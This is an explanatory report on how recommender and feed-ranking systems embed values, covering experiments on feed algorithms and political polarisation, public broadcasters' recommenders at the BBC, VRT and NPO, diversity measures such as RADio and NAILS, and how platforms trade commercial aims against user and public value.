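Many critics of engagement ranking propose the simpler remedy of showing posts in chronological order. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users such a feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also left polarisation unchanged.

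*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that feed algorithms can affect politics. In 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the newest-first feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

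As in the Meta experiment, switching the algorithmic feed off did not change people's political attitudes, but switching it on did. People who moved to the algorithmic feed gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, by 0.11 standard deviations, and were 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president. They also began following more conservative activists. When people turn the algorithm off, they keep following the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence may remain. But the people who had chosen the newest-first feed may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

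Neither switch affected affective polarisation, even though the algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations, and the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues had found that it favoured angry political tweets. One possible reason is that a newest-first feed can still contain plenty of hostility if a person follows hostile accounts. Targeting hostile posts directly might therefore reduce polarisation even though changing the order of posts didn't.

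Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and published the results in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week seeing far fewer posts that expressed at least four of the eight threats. Others saw more of these posts than usual. Each group had its own control group.

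| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The opposite results in the two groups are good evidence that the posts themselves affected people's feelings. Most participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few were likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise. Seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly have increased warmth by anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The emotional effects also seem to have been brief, since the emotions people reported for the whole week did not change significantly.

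The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares, though most of the differences pointed towards less engagement with fewer hostile posts. The researchers say a larger study might detect an effect, but their data suggest it would be small. Removing hostility may therefore slightly reduce a platform's engagement.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with these 2.1 degrees and see the beginnings of a replicable result. The figures measure slightly different things, because the 2.1 degrees are extra warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees are a narrowing of the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Some of that narrowing came from people liking their own party less, which is not obviously good for society.

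Defenders of these rankings argue that small effects matter because a platform could apply them to everyone indefinitely. One-off exercises, such as watching a video or taking a quiz, reduce the gap in warmth by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect tends to wear off. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Jonathan Stray calls the effects of a ranking change permanent and potentially compounding. The effect may well last while the ranking stays in place, but the evidence that it compounds is weak. Several months of changed feeds in the Challenge produced no larger effect than one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, though the rankings differed.

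### Turning down the loudest accounts

William Brady and colleagues tested a way to reduce the influence of the most extreme users without scoring any post for hostility. They ran the experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets people choose feeds made by outsiders. About 2,000 users spent eight weeks around the 2024 election with one of three feeds, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). One ranked posts by engagement, as large platforms do. Another, called "diversified extremity", showed the few accounts that engagement ranking amplifies most less prominently. The third showed the newest posts first.

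The researchers had not designed their algorithm to avoid any kind of content, but it showed people fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed did. Its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. People with the engagement feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other political side. Correcting that mistake would be useful even if nobody's own feelings changed, because people who think everyone around them strongly dislikes the other side may keep moderate opinions to themselves.

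This result differs from that of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where people reported a worse experience. One possible reason is that Brady and colleagues' algorithm showed more posts from ordinary users, while the least popular rankings in the Challenge added news and surprising political posts. The two studies also asked about different things. A platform can't assume that users will like or dislike a feed just because it is less divisive.

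These benefits may not require the new algorithm. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the newest-first feed also gave people a positive experience with less contentious content. But when a service has too many posts to read in order, the company has to select some, and reducing the influence of a few loud accounts could be more practical than abandoning ranking.

### Who decides what counts as hostile?

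A ranking that demotes "antidemocratic" posts gives whoever defines the word some power over political debate. The definition can be contentious even when it doesn't mention a party. Opposition to cooperation between the parties is one of the eight threats, but a voter may have good reasons to oppose a particular compromise. The requirement that a post express at least four threats protects someone who only rejects one deal. In an exploratory analysis, however, Piccardi and colleagues found that posts opposing cooperation were among those that best predicted colder feelings towards the other party. A company that wanted the largest effect would have an incentive to demote such posts.

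The filters in the Challenging Stereotypes ranking also excluded strongly liberal, strongly conservative and very pessimistic posts. This treats the two parties alike but favours moderate and cheerful views over radical and gloomy ones. Rankings that penalise moral outrage have a similar bias. A post that angrily exposes police violence might rank below a calm post about gardening, even though the public needs the first more. Brady and colleagues avoid judging content directly, but reducing the influence of extreme users also makes it harder for a small movement to be heard, including one that later turns out to be right.

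Stray and colleagues accept that disagreement is a normal part of democracy and aim to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. They measured dislike between supporters of different parties because it may lead people to tolerate undemocratic behaviour or violence, though they acknowledge that some political scientists find little evidence for this. Their experiment reduced dislike slightly but produced no detectable change in support for violence, so the benefit to democracy remains unproven. Reducing dislike may be worthwhile in itself, but that is a more modest reason to change what millions of people read.

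People also disagree about what a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans judge which of 19 basic values appeared in a selection of 5,211 posts. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement was low overall, and a standard language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other.

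Epstein and colleagues improved the predictions by adapting the model to each person's own judgements. That could help a user who wants more posts about humility, but it works less well for a societal value such as reducing hostility between groups. If the feed demoted only what each user considered hostile, strong partisans could keep seeing attacks on the other side because they considered them fair comment. A ranking meant to reduce hostility between groups needs a definition of hostility that both groups can accept.

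Even with a shared definition, software makes many mistakes. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked two people to label 300 YouTube videos as problematic (conspiratorial or extreme) or not. The two labellers' agreement was 0.44 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and a third person settled their disagreements. A language model found 88% of the problematic videos, but only 62% of the videos it flagged were problematic.

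The instructions given to the model also affect which political views a feed shows, even when they don't mention societal values. Ghasemian and colleagues obtained people's viewing histories and had three language models reorder YouTube's recommendations for them. When the instructions mentioned only the person's interests, all three models narrowed the range of political views, and two promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. Adding a request to broaden the range of views and demote these videos greatly reduced the problem with every model, and the recommendations still matched people's interests better than YouTube's own order. No viewers saw the new rankings, so the effect on their behaviour is unknown.

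A company can't avoid these judgements by keeping engagement ranking, since X's ordinary feed also changed people's political opinions. It can make its judgements easier to challenge by publishing its definitions and error rates, and by checking whether it wrongly demotes one party's posts more often than the other's. Piccardi and colleagues found similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, but a ranking can affect both groups of readers equally and still demote many more posts from one party.

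### What creators would do

All the field experiments changed what some people saw while leaving the rest of the platform alone. A politician would never notice if an angry post lost a few thousand readers who had installed a browser extension, but might write differently if Facebook demoted such posts for everyone. Stray and colleagues think this would make the benefits of a platform-wide change larger. They also point out that their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and that people who become less hostile tend to share fewer hostile posts.

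Creators might instead learn to score well with the ranking software without becoming more constructive. Before the experiment began, the researchers dropped a classifier meant to reward nuance because it turned out to respond mostly to the length of a comment. If a large platform had used it, people could have gained readers by padding their posts. Someone could also open an attack on immigrants with a touching personal story to earn a higher score for compassion. Approval from both camps would be harder to fake than compassionate wording, although organised groups could still pose as members of the other side.

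Members of the team are working on GreenEarth, a project that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or build prosocial feeds. This should show whether people keep using such a feed when they aren't paid to. Researchers will learn less about creators, who will still be able to use angry posts to get attention from everyone who hasn't chosen a prosocial feed.

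## How do public service and news organisations build their values into recommendations?

A public broadcaster has a duty to serve the public, usually under a law, a charter or a contract with the government, whereas a social network can choose whether to rank its feed for the public good. The broadcaster's catalogue is also easier to work with. The BBC makes or commissions nearly everything it recommends, so editors have checked each programme and article before any software ranks it. They still have to decide what each person should see, because a viewer who is shown only crime dramas can be poorly served even if every programme is good.

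The European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, sums up their duties in six values. The table follows the definitions in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), a study based on interviews at the BBC and six other European broadcasters in 2021. It also adds a question that each value raises for a recommender.

| Value | What broadcasters commit to | Question for a recommender |
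|---|---|---|
| Universality | Reach every part of society and create a shared public sphere | Does it serve people who rarely visit? |
| Independence | Stay impartial and free of political and commercial influence | Does it favour one side of an argument? |
| Excellence | Keep high professional standards | Does it promote the best work or the easiest to click? |
| Diversity | Offer varied genres, views and people | Does a regular viewer come across anything unfamiliar? |
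| Accountability | Explain decisions, correct mistakes and accept scrutiny | Can anyone find out why an item appeared? |
| Innovation | Develop new formats, technologies and ways to reach people | Does an unusual new programme stand a chance? |

The Institute found that development teams focused on universality and diversity, which are easier to quantify, and gave less attention to values such as accountability.

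### Why broadcasters personalise

Lord Reith, who led the BBC in its early years, was proud that "the genius and the fool, the wealthy and the poor listen simultaneously". Personalisation gives up some of that shared experience. But universality also means reaching everyone, and a broadcaster can't inform people who never use it. Public broadcasters have been losing their audiences to streaming services. By September 2020, 60% of British households subscribed to one, up from 49% a year earlier. People aged 16 to 34 watched more BBC programmes on subscription services (4.7 minutes a day) than on iPlayer, the BBC's own service (2.5 minutes).

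Large catalogues are another reason to personalise. BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio service, has more than 200,000 items, and an editor could fit only a tiny fraction of them on a home page. A supporter of personalisation told Gartry (2024) that publishers produce a lot that nobody will ever discover, and that making the important stories easy to find would help build a better society.

The case for personalising is partly untested. Staff at most of the broadcasters told the Ada Lovelace Institute that audiences now expect personalisation, but few could offer evidence. When Channel 4, a publicly owned British broadcaster funded by advertising, tested a new recommender against its existing system, it found no significant effect. Its former head of data science said the old system was already fairly good and technical constraints had limited the new one.

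### How BBC editors test a recommender

The BBC began with a modest news recommender. Partway through an article, a box headed "You might be interested in" offers four more. The software represents each article as a list of numbers, based on its distinctive words and the tags editors gave it, then looks for articles with similar numbers, so it doesn't need to know what the reader has read before. BBC News also wanted a method that was easy to explain, because any suspicion of bias could damage its reputation.

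The data scientists first compared versions using standard measures, such as whether the reader opened one of the four articles within 30 minutes, how recent the articles were and how much they differed from each other. Some versions scored better on these measures, but editors didn't like them. The editors asked for more "depth" or "breadth", which nobody had a formula for.

So the team tested the recommendations by having editors grade each list as appropriate, satisfactory, inappropriate or unacceptable, and explain why. The data scientists then adjusted the software and showed the editors new lists. Both sides had agreed in advance that the software would pass if no lists were unacceptable and at most 10% were inappropriate.

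This method captures qualities that the standard measures miss, but editors can grade only a small sample. If 1% of a recommender's lists are unacceptable, editors who grade 50 lists chosen at random will find no unacceptable ones about 60% of the time. The BBC's editors improve their chances of finding them by choosing difficult articles, such as those on political, legal or distressing subjects, and by checking the live system every week. The team acknowledged that editors could not do this if every reader got a different list.

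The BBC also writes some of its values into "business rules", which filter or reorder what the software selects. The rules for the news recommender block old articles and those in the wrong language, and cover elections, children's safety and contempt of court. A BBC editor describes a softer rule for stories about suicide or eating disorders, which ranks them lower so that they appear only when highly relevant. Such rules are good at preventing a specific harm, but less useful for a goal like helping people understand the world, because nobody can list all the articles that would achieve it.

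Once a recommender is running, the BBC's default measure of success is the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on. Its teams consider this rough and want a better measure. For now, editors decide whether a system is fit to release, but the figures engineers see every day after release mostly measure engagement.

### Broadening tastes in Flanders

Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025), in *Public service algorithms*, compared the BBC with VRT, the public broadcaster for the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They read both organisations' strategy documents and interviewed 16 of their staff in 2024. British media policy sets no specific requirements for the BBC's recommendation algorithms, but VRT's contract with the Flemish government for 2021 to 2025 required it to develop a recommender that broadens people's tastes.

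To show that it was doing so, VRT had to measure taste. It sorts what each person watches on its streaming service, VRT MAX, into six categories, which are mostly genres. Someone who watches only one category gets a "taste score" of 0, and someone who divides their viewing equally among all six gets 100. VRT told the Ada Lovelace Institute that it used entropy to measure how evenly a person's viewing was spread. This is the quantity H that measured uncertainty about a new user in the section on stated wishes. A formula that fits both descriptions is

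taste score = 100 × H / log₂ 6

where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is the share of viewing in each category.

| What a person watches | Taste score |
|---|---|
| Only drama | 0 |
| 90% drama, 10% documentaries | 18 |
| Half drama, half documentaries | 39 |
| Half sport, half quiz shows | 39 |
| All six categories equally | 100 |

The score is simple to explain and easy to track over time. But it counts any change of genre equally, so a drama fan who takes up quiz shows raises the score as much as one who takes up documentaries. It also ignores differences within a genre. A VRT director pointed out that a programme about how sport brings a community together counts the same as a football match, and wants the algorithm to give programmes like the first more weight.

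Flanders' media regulator reported that between September and December 2022, taste scores doubled among people who had low scores when VRT MAX launched. The algorithm may not have caused all of this rise. Someone who happened to watch only one drama series that summer would have had a low score, which would probably have risen by Christmas anyway. The regulator also credited VRT's editors with part of the increase, and VRT says scores vary over the year. A comparison with a randomly chosen group that used an ordinary recommender would have shown how much of the rise the algorithm caused.

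VRT feels the same competitive pressure as other broadcasters. One of its researchers told Iordache and colleagues that a commercial company could simply "give you more of the same and know you will be watching". The manager of VRT MAX said that the data team no longer talked much about broadening tastes, because the algorithm was in place and the team had other priorities. The contract led VRT to build the system but doesn't seem to have kept staff working to improve it.

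### Growth before breadth at the BBC

BBC managers were warier of pushing varied programmes at people. The chief product officer said the algorithm should first find out what someone likes and encourage them to use the BBC more. The BBC would try to broaden what they watched only once it had "earned our place". The director of iPlayer feared that the service would otherwise seem to be "trying too hard to push certain things".

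The BBC can justify this order by its duty of universality, since it has to attract people before it can offer them anything new. The order is sensible for newcomers, but unless somebody decides when the first stage ends, a person who visits twice a month may never reach the second. Growth is also much easier to measure than breadth, so a team under pressure could keep delaying the second stage. The BBC could avoid this by setting a limit, such as including one unfamiliar programme in each row after a viewer's tenth visit.

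Editors can also broaden what people see. They choose everything on much of iPlayer's home page, and in some rows they choose the programmes while software orders them for each viewer. In early 2024, VRT's editors and algorithms each controlled about half of VRT MAX, and editors reserved the most prominent position for programmes they thought mattered to everyone in Flanders. A recommender that gives people more of what they like narrows their viewing less if editors use the row above it to show everyone the same documentary.

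### Scoring public value

NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, tried to measure public value directly. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a panel of 1,500 experts and ordinary citizens rated programmes from 1 to 100, taking into account each programme's range of people and viewpoints. NPO then calculated the average rating of everything each user had watched, and aimed to raise that average. In one section of its service, it combined the ratings with predictions of what people would watch.

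When NPO gave public value too much weight, far fewer people watched what it recommended, so it settled on a low weight. A low weight can sometimes deliver more public value because more people watch the recommended programmes. Suppose a documentary has a public value rating of 80 and 5% of people who see the recommendation watch it, while a drama has a rating of 50 and 10% watch it. For every 100 people who see each recommendation, the documentary delivers 5 × 80 = 400 points of public value and the drama 10 × 50 = 500.

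NPO's target of a higher average could hide such a loss. A woman who watches one documentary rated 80 and nine comedies rated 40 has an average of 44. If she stops watching the comedies, her average rises to 80, although she gets less from the service. The target would work better alongside a measure of how much people watch. A single rating also combines qualities that may conflict, such as impartiality and originality, and the Institute warns against relying on one number for all of them.

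### What is diversity for?

Most broadcasters in the Institute's study measured diversity by counting genres or different items. Few measured the range of viewpoints, partly because this requires much more detailed labels. The choice of measure also depends on why a broadcaster wants diversity.

Helberger (2015) asked in *Merely Facilitating or Actively Stimulating Diverse Media Choices?* whether public service media should use profiling to guide people towards more diverse choices. Her later work on news recommenders describes four models of democracy, each with a different role for the news. Suppose a local news site has 100 opinion pieces about a planned motorway, half in favour and half against. About 70% of residents support the road, and many of the opponents are tenants who would lose their homes. The site recommends ten pieces to a reader, eight in favour and two against.

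| Model of democracy | What the news is for | A list of ten that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Helping individuals pursue their own interests | 8 for, 2 against, if that fits the reader's interests |
| Participatory | Preparing citizens to take part, by reflecting the main views in society | 7 for, 3 against |
| Deliberative | Bringing people together to weigh opposing arguments | 5 for, 5 against |
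| Critical | Amplifying people who usually go unheard | 3 for, 7 against |

The models don't set exact quotas, and these numbers are only illustrative. But an engineer can't work from an editor's request for "more diversity" alone, because the existing list would already satisfy the liberal model while falling well short of the critical one.

Once editors have chosen a model, they can measure how far a list is from it. RADio, a set of measures that Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by comparing the mix in a list with a reference mix, such as everything available that day. It relies on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If P is the available mix, Q is the recommended mix and M is the average of the two, then

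divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

In the example, P is 50% for and 50% against, Q is 80% and 20%, and M is 65% and 35%. The first sum is 0.068 and the second is 0.078, so the divergence is 0.073.

People pay most attention to the top of a list, so RADio also weights items by position. One way to do this is to give each item a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so the first counts for 1, the second for ½ and the tenth for 1/10.

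| Where the two opposing pieces appear | Their share of the total weight | Divergence from the 50/50 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Every place counts equally | 20% | 0.073 |
| Places 9 and 10 | 7% | 0.18 |
| Places 1 and 2 | 51% | Almost 0 |

The reader gets the same ten pieces in every row, but the order can make the list either very lopsided or almost balanced.

The measure shows different things depending on the reference mix. Comparing a list of recommendations with the reader's own history, which RADio calls calibration, suits the liberal model. Comparing two readers' lists shows fragmentation, or how little the lists have in common, which matters most in the deliberative model. Other RADio measures cover viewpoints, minority voices and emotional tone.

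A divergence doesn't show which way a list leans, since two pieces for the road and eight against would also give 0.073. The measures also depend on accurate labels, so the result will be wrong if software mistakes a sarcastic attack on the motorway for praise.

### Shifting the mix towards an editorial target

*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) introduced NAILS, a method that moves a site's overall mix of recommendations towards a target without retraining its recommender. The study used data from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, and two of the researchers work for the media group that owns it.

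The method starts with the recommender's usual prediction of how likely a reader is to choose each article. It multiplies that prediction by a correction for the article's category:

new score = old score × (target share of category / current share of category)

Suppose a site's recommender gives politics 25% of the total across all readers, entertainment 50% and sport 25%, but the editors want 50% politics, 25% entertainment and 25% sport. NAILS doubles every politics score, halves every entertainment score and leaves sport scores unchanged. It then rescales each reader's scores so that they add up to 1.

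| | Politics | Entertainment | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment fan, before | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Entertainment fan, after | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| Politics fan, before | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Politics fan, after | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Whole site, before | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Whole site, after | 45% | 29% | 25% |

The entertainment fan still gets more entertainment than anything else. The order of articles within each category also stays the same, so the celebrity story she would like best remains her top celebrity story. The site as a whole gets close to the target but doesn't reach it. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is approximate, because it keeps the balance between readers fixed. Editors can also choose how much of the correction to apply, from 0 (the original recommender) to 1 (the full correction).

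A test of NAILS on past data from *Ekstra Bladet* used two targets. The editorial target copied the category mix of the articles editors had made available, and the uniform target gave every category an equal share. The test compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each list one article at a time to match a target. The table shows how far the average reader's ten articles were from the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

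| | Editorial target: before | Editorial target: best result | Uniform target: before | Uniform target: best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAILS, taking the ten highest scores | 3.80 | 3.42 | 4.87 | 3.16 |
| NAILS, drawing ten at random in proportion to their scores | 2.06 | 2.03 | 3.89 | 2.51 |
| CaliRec | 3.80 | 0.50 | 4.87 | 0.03 |

CaliRec matched both targets far more closely than NAILS in individual lists. With the editorial target, most of NAILS's apparent advantage came from drawing articles at random, which brought the figure down to 2.06 before NAILS corrected any scores. But NAILS aims to change the mix across the whole site while letting individual readers' lists differ. When Kruse and colleagues combined everyone's lists, NAILS came closer than CaliRec to the editorial target, though CaliRec was still closer to the uniform one.

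Accuracy here means how reliably the system ranked articles that people had clicked above those they had passed over. It rose with the editorial target, and was slightly higher with NAILS than with CaliRec. With the uniform target, it generally fell. This makes sense if editors already choose a mix with their readers in mind, whereas equal shares would give opinion pieces, which make up 3% of the articles in the data, as much room as entertainment, which makes up 23%.

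The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but the editorial target differed little from what *Ekstra Bladet* was already offering. An editor who wanted twice as much foreign news might have to accept a loss of accuracy. Past clicks also can't show how readers would respond to a different selection, and Kruse and colleagues say the method still needs live trials. The test also used only broad categories, so a site could meet its target for "news" with ten articles that all took the same side.

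### Lessons from a live newsletter

Running a live service raises problems that tests on past data leave out. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research project that has emailed personalised daily newsletters of Associated Press stories since January 2025. The researchers expected three decades of work on news recommendation to guide them, but found little they could use directly.

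They had no reading history for their new subscribers, so they trained a recommender on a public dataset from another news service. The model, the same type that Kruse and colleagues used, took only headlines as input, so it couldn't use the Associated Press's detailed labels for the people, places and topics in each story. The newsletter also seemed to favour some topics over others, perhaps because those topics were more common in the training data.

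The POPROX team found stated preferences harder to include than expected. Some people want sport every day and others never want it, so POPROX asks subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. The team found no published news recommender that combined stated preferences like these with clicks, so it gave the model a written definition of each topic as if it were a headline. The system calculates separate scores for interest and lack of interest, subtracts one from the other and merges the result with a ranking based on clicks.

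The team then had to decide how much the requests should count. Few standard tests measure whether a system follows people's requests, so the team mostly judges by reading the recommendations. They also worry that giving subscribers more control could displace news that people need but wouldn't request. A public broadcaster would face both problems.

Combining editors' choices with personalised recommendations also proved difficult. Newspapers do this with sections, such as top stories for everyone followed by a personal selection, but researchers have mostly studied single ranked lists. The Associated Press sends POPROX the top ten stories on each topic but doesn't say which are the most important overall. POPROX's newsletter therefore contains one personalised list, and the agency's choice of what to publish is the only editorial control.

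Many subscribers read the headlines without opening any stories, so a lack of clicks doesn't mean they are dissatisfied. POPROX sends a short weekly survey to find out, but very few people answer it, a problem large platforms also have with their surveys.

Higley and colleagues recommend testing the whole service, including its filters and rules, as well as the model at its centre. A test can be as simple as checking whether sport still appears in the newsletter of a subscriber who has said she has no interest in it. They also recommend looking beyond averages to find which readers and topics the system serves badly, which is close to what universality requires.

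### Do editors' targets override the audience?

A viewer who wants a comedy could reasonably object to a service that keeps offering her documentaries because a panel rated them highly. She pays for the broadcaster, yet its editors seem to think they know better than she does what she should watch. This is again a charge of paternalism, but here the broadcaster has a duty to educate her.

Broadcasters can reply that they have always made such choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the front page, the prime-time slot and the top story on the evening news as forms of recommendation. A scheduler who placed a documentary between two popular comedies hoped viewers would stay for it.

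Editorial steering is not new, but a personalised list is harder for critics to check than a schedule. Everyone could see the schedule, so a critic could count how often each party appeared and complain, whereas only one person sees a personalised list. The BBC and other broadcasters have traditionally aimed for balance over time, with a range of views across a channel's output, but someone who receives individual items may hear only one side. Broadcasters therefore need to check the balance of what each person sees, which they never had to do with a schedule.

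A recommender can also put more pressure on some people than on others. A schedule offered everybody the same documentary, but a system with taste scores could push hardest on people whose scores suggest narrow tastes. The Institute adds that automation applies one interpretation of a value repeatedly, while editors can adapt to circumstances and changing norms. If that interpretation is wrong, the mistake affects every user.

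In one respect, audiences have more power than they used to. A viewer with three channels had few alternatives to a documentary, but now she can open Netflix. NPO's viewers ignored its recommendations when it pushed public value too hard. The evidence from NPO and VRT suggests that editorial targets are more likely to have too little influence than to override what people want.

Being free to leave doesn't amount to consent, though. NPO found that many viewers weren't interested in why they got a particular recommendation, but they may still care about the broadcaster's aims. The Institute suggests involving audience members in setting those aims, which NPO partly did by including ordinary citizens on its panel. VRT's target instead gets its authority from the agreement of an elected government, but this could also let politicians influence what people watch.

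The comedy fan's objection would be strong if the service hid comedies from her or secretly lowered their ranking. It is much weaker if the service keeps comedies near the top and offers "something different" in a clearly labelled row that she can turn off. She would then have more control than the old schedule gave her, and the broadcaster could learn from how many people turned the row off.

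## How are commercial aims traded off against the others, and at what cost?

When the Dutch broadcaster NPO gave public value too much weight, far fewer people watched what it recommended. A commercial service faces the same difficulty and also has to make money. Jannach and Zanker (2022), in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, give the example of a hotel booking site that has to serve three interests with one list. The guest wants the hotel that suits them best, a hotel chain wants to fill whichever of its hotels has spare rooms, and the site earns most from the hotel that pays the highest commission.

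### Three ways to combine aims

Suppose a service has one place to fill and three items to choose from, each scored separately for revenue and public value.

| | Revenue | Public value |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1.0 | 0 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Item C | 0 | 1.0 |

An option is Pareto-efficient if no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. All three items are efficient. An item that scored 0.3 on both aims would not be, because B scores higher on both. A company loses nothing by discarding inefficient options, but it still has to choose among the efficient ones.

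The usual method is a weighted sum, like the value function in the opening section:

score = w × revenue + (1 − w) × public value

Item A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B always scores 0.4. Because w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so B never comes first, whatever weight the company chooses.

A company can instead use a constraint, which sets a minimum for one aim while the system maximises another. If an item must score at least 0.3 on both aims, A and C are excluded and B ranks first.

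Reranking adjusts the list after the service has ranked it by the original scores. Suppose the service ranks items by revenue, then adds 0.7 to the score of any item with a public value of at least 0.3. B rises from 0.4 to 1.1 and overtakes A, which has 1.0, while C rises from 0 to 0.7. With a boost of 0.5, A would stay first.

The items are the same under each method, so the choice of method is a choice of values. A weighted sum lets enough revenue make up for an item having no public value, whereas a minimum requirement for public value does not.

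It also matters whether the floor applies to each item or to the whole feed. A service that showed A 70% of the time and C 30% would average 0.7 for revenue and 0.3 for public value. It would meet a floor of 0.3 across the feed and earn more than if it showed B every time, which would average 0.4 for revenue. But a user who skipped every C would get no public value, so someone has to decide whether offering C is enough.

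Weights and floors also respond differently when circumstances change. A weight in effect sets how much revenue the company will give up for a given amount of public value, while a floor sets the amount of public value it will provide, whatever revenue that takes. With equal weights, A and C tie at 0.5. If advertisers pay double in December, A's score rises to 1.0 and C disappears from the top of the feed. Under the feed-wide floor, C keeps its 30% of showings, and the company gives up more revenue to keep it there.

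### Can software choose the weights?

Weighted sums are still a common way to trade off these aims. *SurvEval* (2026), a paper on reranking, adds up several kinds of value using weights that engineers set by hand, although its software learns to balance the same aims during training.

Other systems choose more of the weights automatically. *UMRE* (2025) describes one that concentrates on whichever aim it is serving worst. In a live test on a short-video platform with more than 400 million users, it raised likes by 5.5%, follows by 2.7%, forwards by 5.0% and comments by 6.4% compared with a fixed formula. All four rose, so the old formula was not Pareto-efficient for these aims. But all four are forms of engagement, so the test can't show what would happen to an aim that conflicts with it.

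Automatic weighting also needs a goal, and the weights depend heavily on it. In *DCEO* (2026), a shopping search engine learned its weights from results over four days. Predicted clicks got 99.9% of the weight when the goal was clicks, 53% when it was the number of purchases, and 40% when it was the value of sales. With the last goal, about a fifth of the weight went to a prediction that seems to concern the most expensive purchases. That prediction got no weight under the other two goals.

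Reranking appeals to engineers because they can add it without rebuilding the main model. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tried it on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service that shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates. The existing ranking was designed to maximise matches, so it kept showing recruiters the candidates who were already popular. Candidates with few matches were much more likely to leave.

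The researchers boosted candidates whom recruiters had contacted fewer than three times recently, as long as they had a reasonable chance of a match. The boost shrank as a candidate appeared near the top of more lists. In a four-week test with about 3,000 recruiters in each group, the odds of a candidate leaving fell by about 4%, and the researchers found no sign that more companies left. The fall could easily be due to chance, so the test mainly shows that the service could spread attention more widely without obvious harm to its paying customers.

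### Does serving users cost money?

Tests of chronological feeds suggest that moving away from ranked feeds can hurt a platform's business. In 2016 Twitter began keeping a random group of users on a newest-first feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed, which usually means fewer advertisements. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

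These experiments show that ranking makes money, but not whether it leaves users better or worse off. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) examined posts that were abusive but did not break Twitter's rules. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of the ranked feed than of the newest-first feed, but people with the ranked feed saw more of them in total because they saw more posts overall. If the share was about 8% higher in the newest-first feed, as Cunningham and colleagues report, people with that feed saw roughly 67 abusive posts for every 100 seen by people with the ranked feed.

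The feeds in these tests ranked items by more than predicted engagement. Most platforms add quality terms, which push down items such as clickbait, and two long experiments show how these terms affect a company's metrics.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. Mainly, this feed no longer demoted clickbait and pages that exist mostly to carry advertisements. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

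YouTube tested demoting videos that its software classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a group without the change.

In both cases, a typical launch test of one or two weeks would probably have shown higher quality as a loss. This is likely because people are slow to learn that a feed is wasting their time, and even slower to change their habits. A company that wants to keep its users for years may therefore profit from a change that looks like a loss at first.

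Even after watch time recovers, the company still has to make up what it lost earlier. Suppose a change lowers watch time by 0.5% for eight weeks and then raises it to 0.1% above its original level. Making up the loss takes another 40 weeks, so a manager with a six-month target has a reason to reject the change.

The evidence for these reversals is also weaker than it may seem. The long-run Facebook and YouTube results come from accounts in books, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large Facebook's two-year loss was. Companies also have little reason to publicise quality improvements that never paid for themselves.

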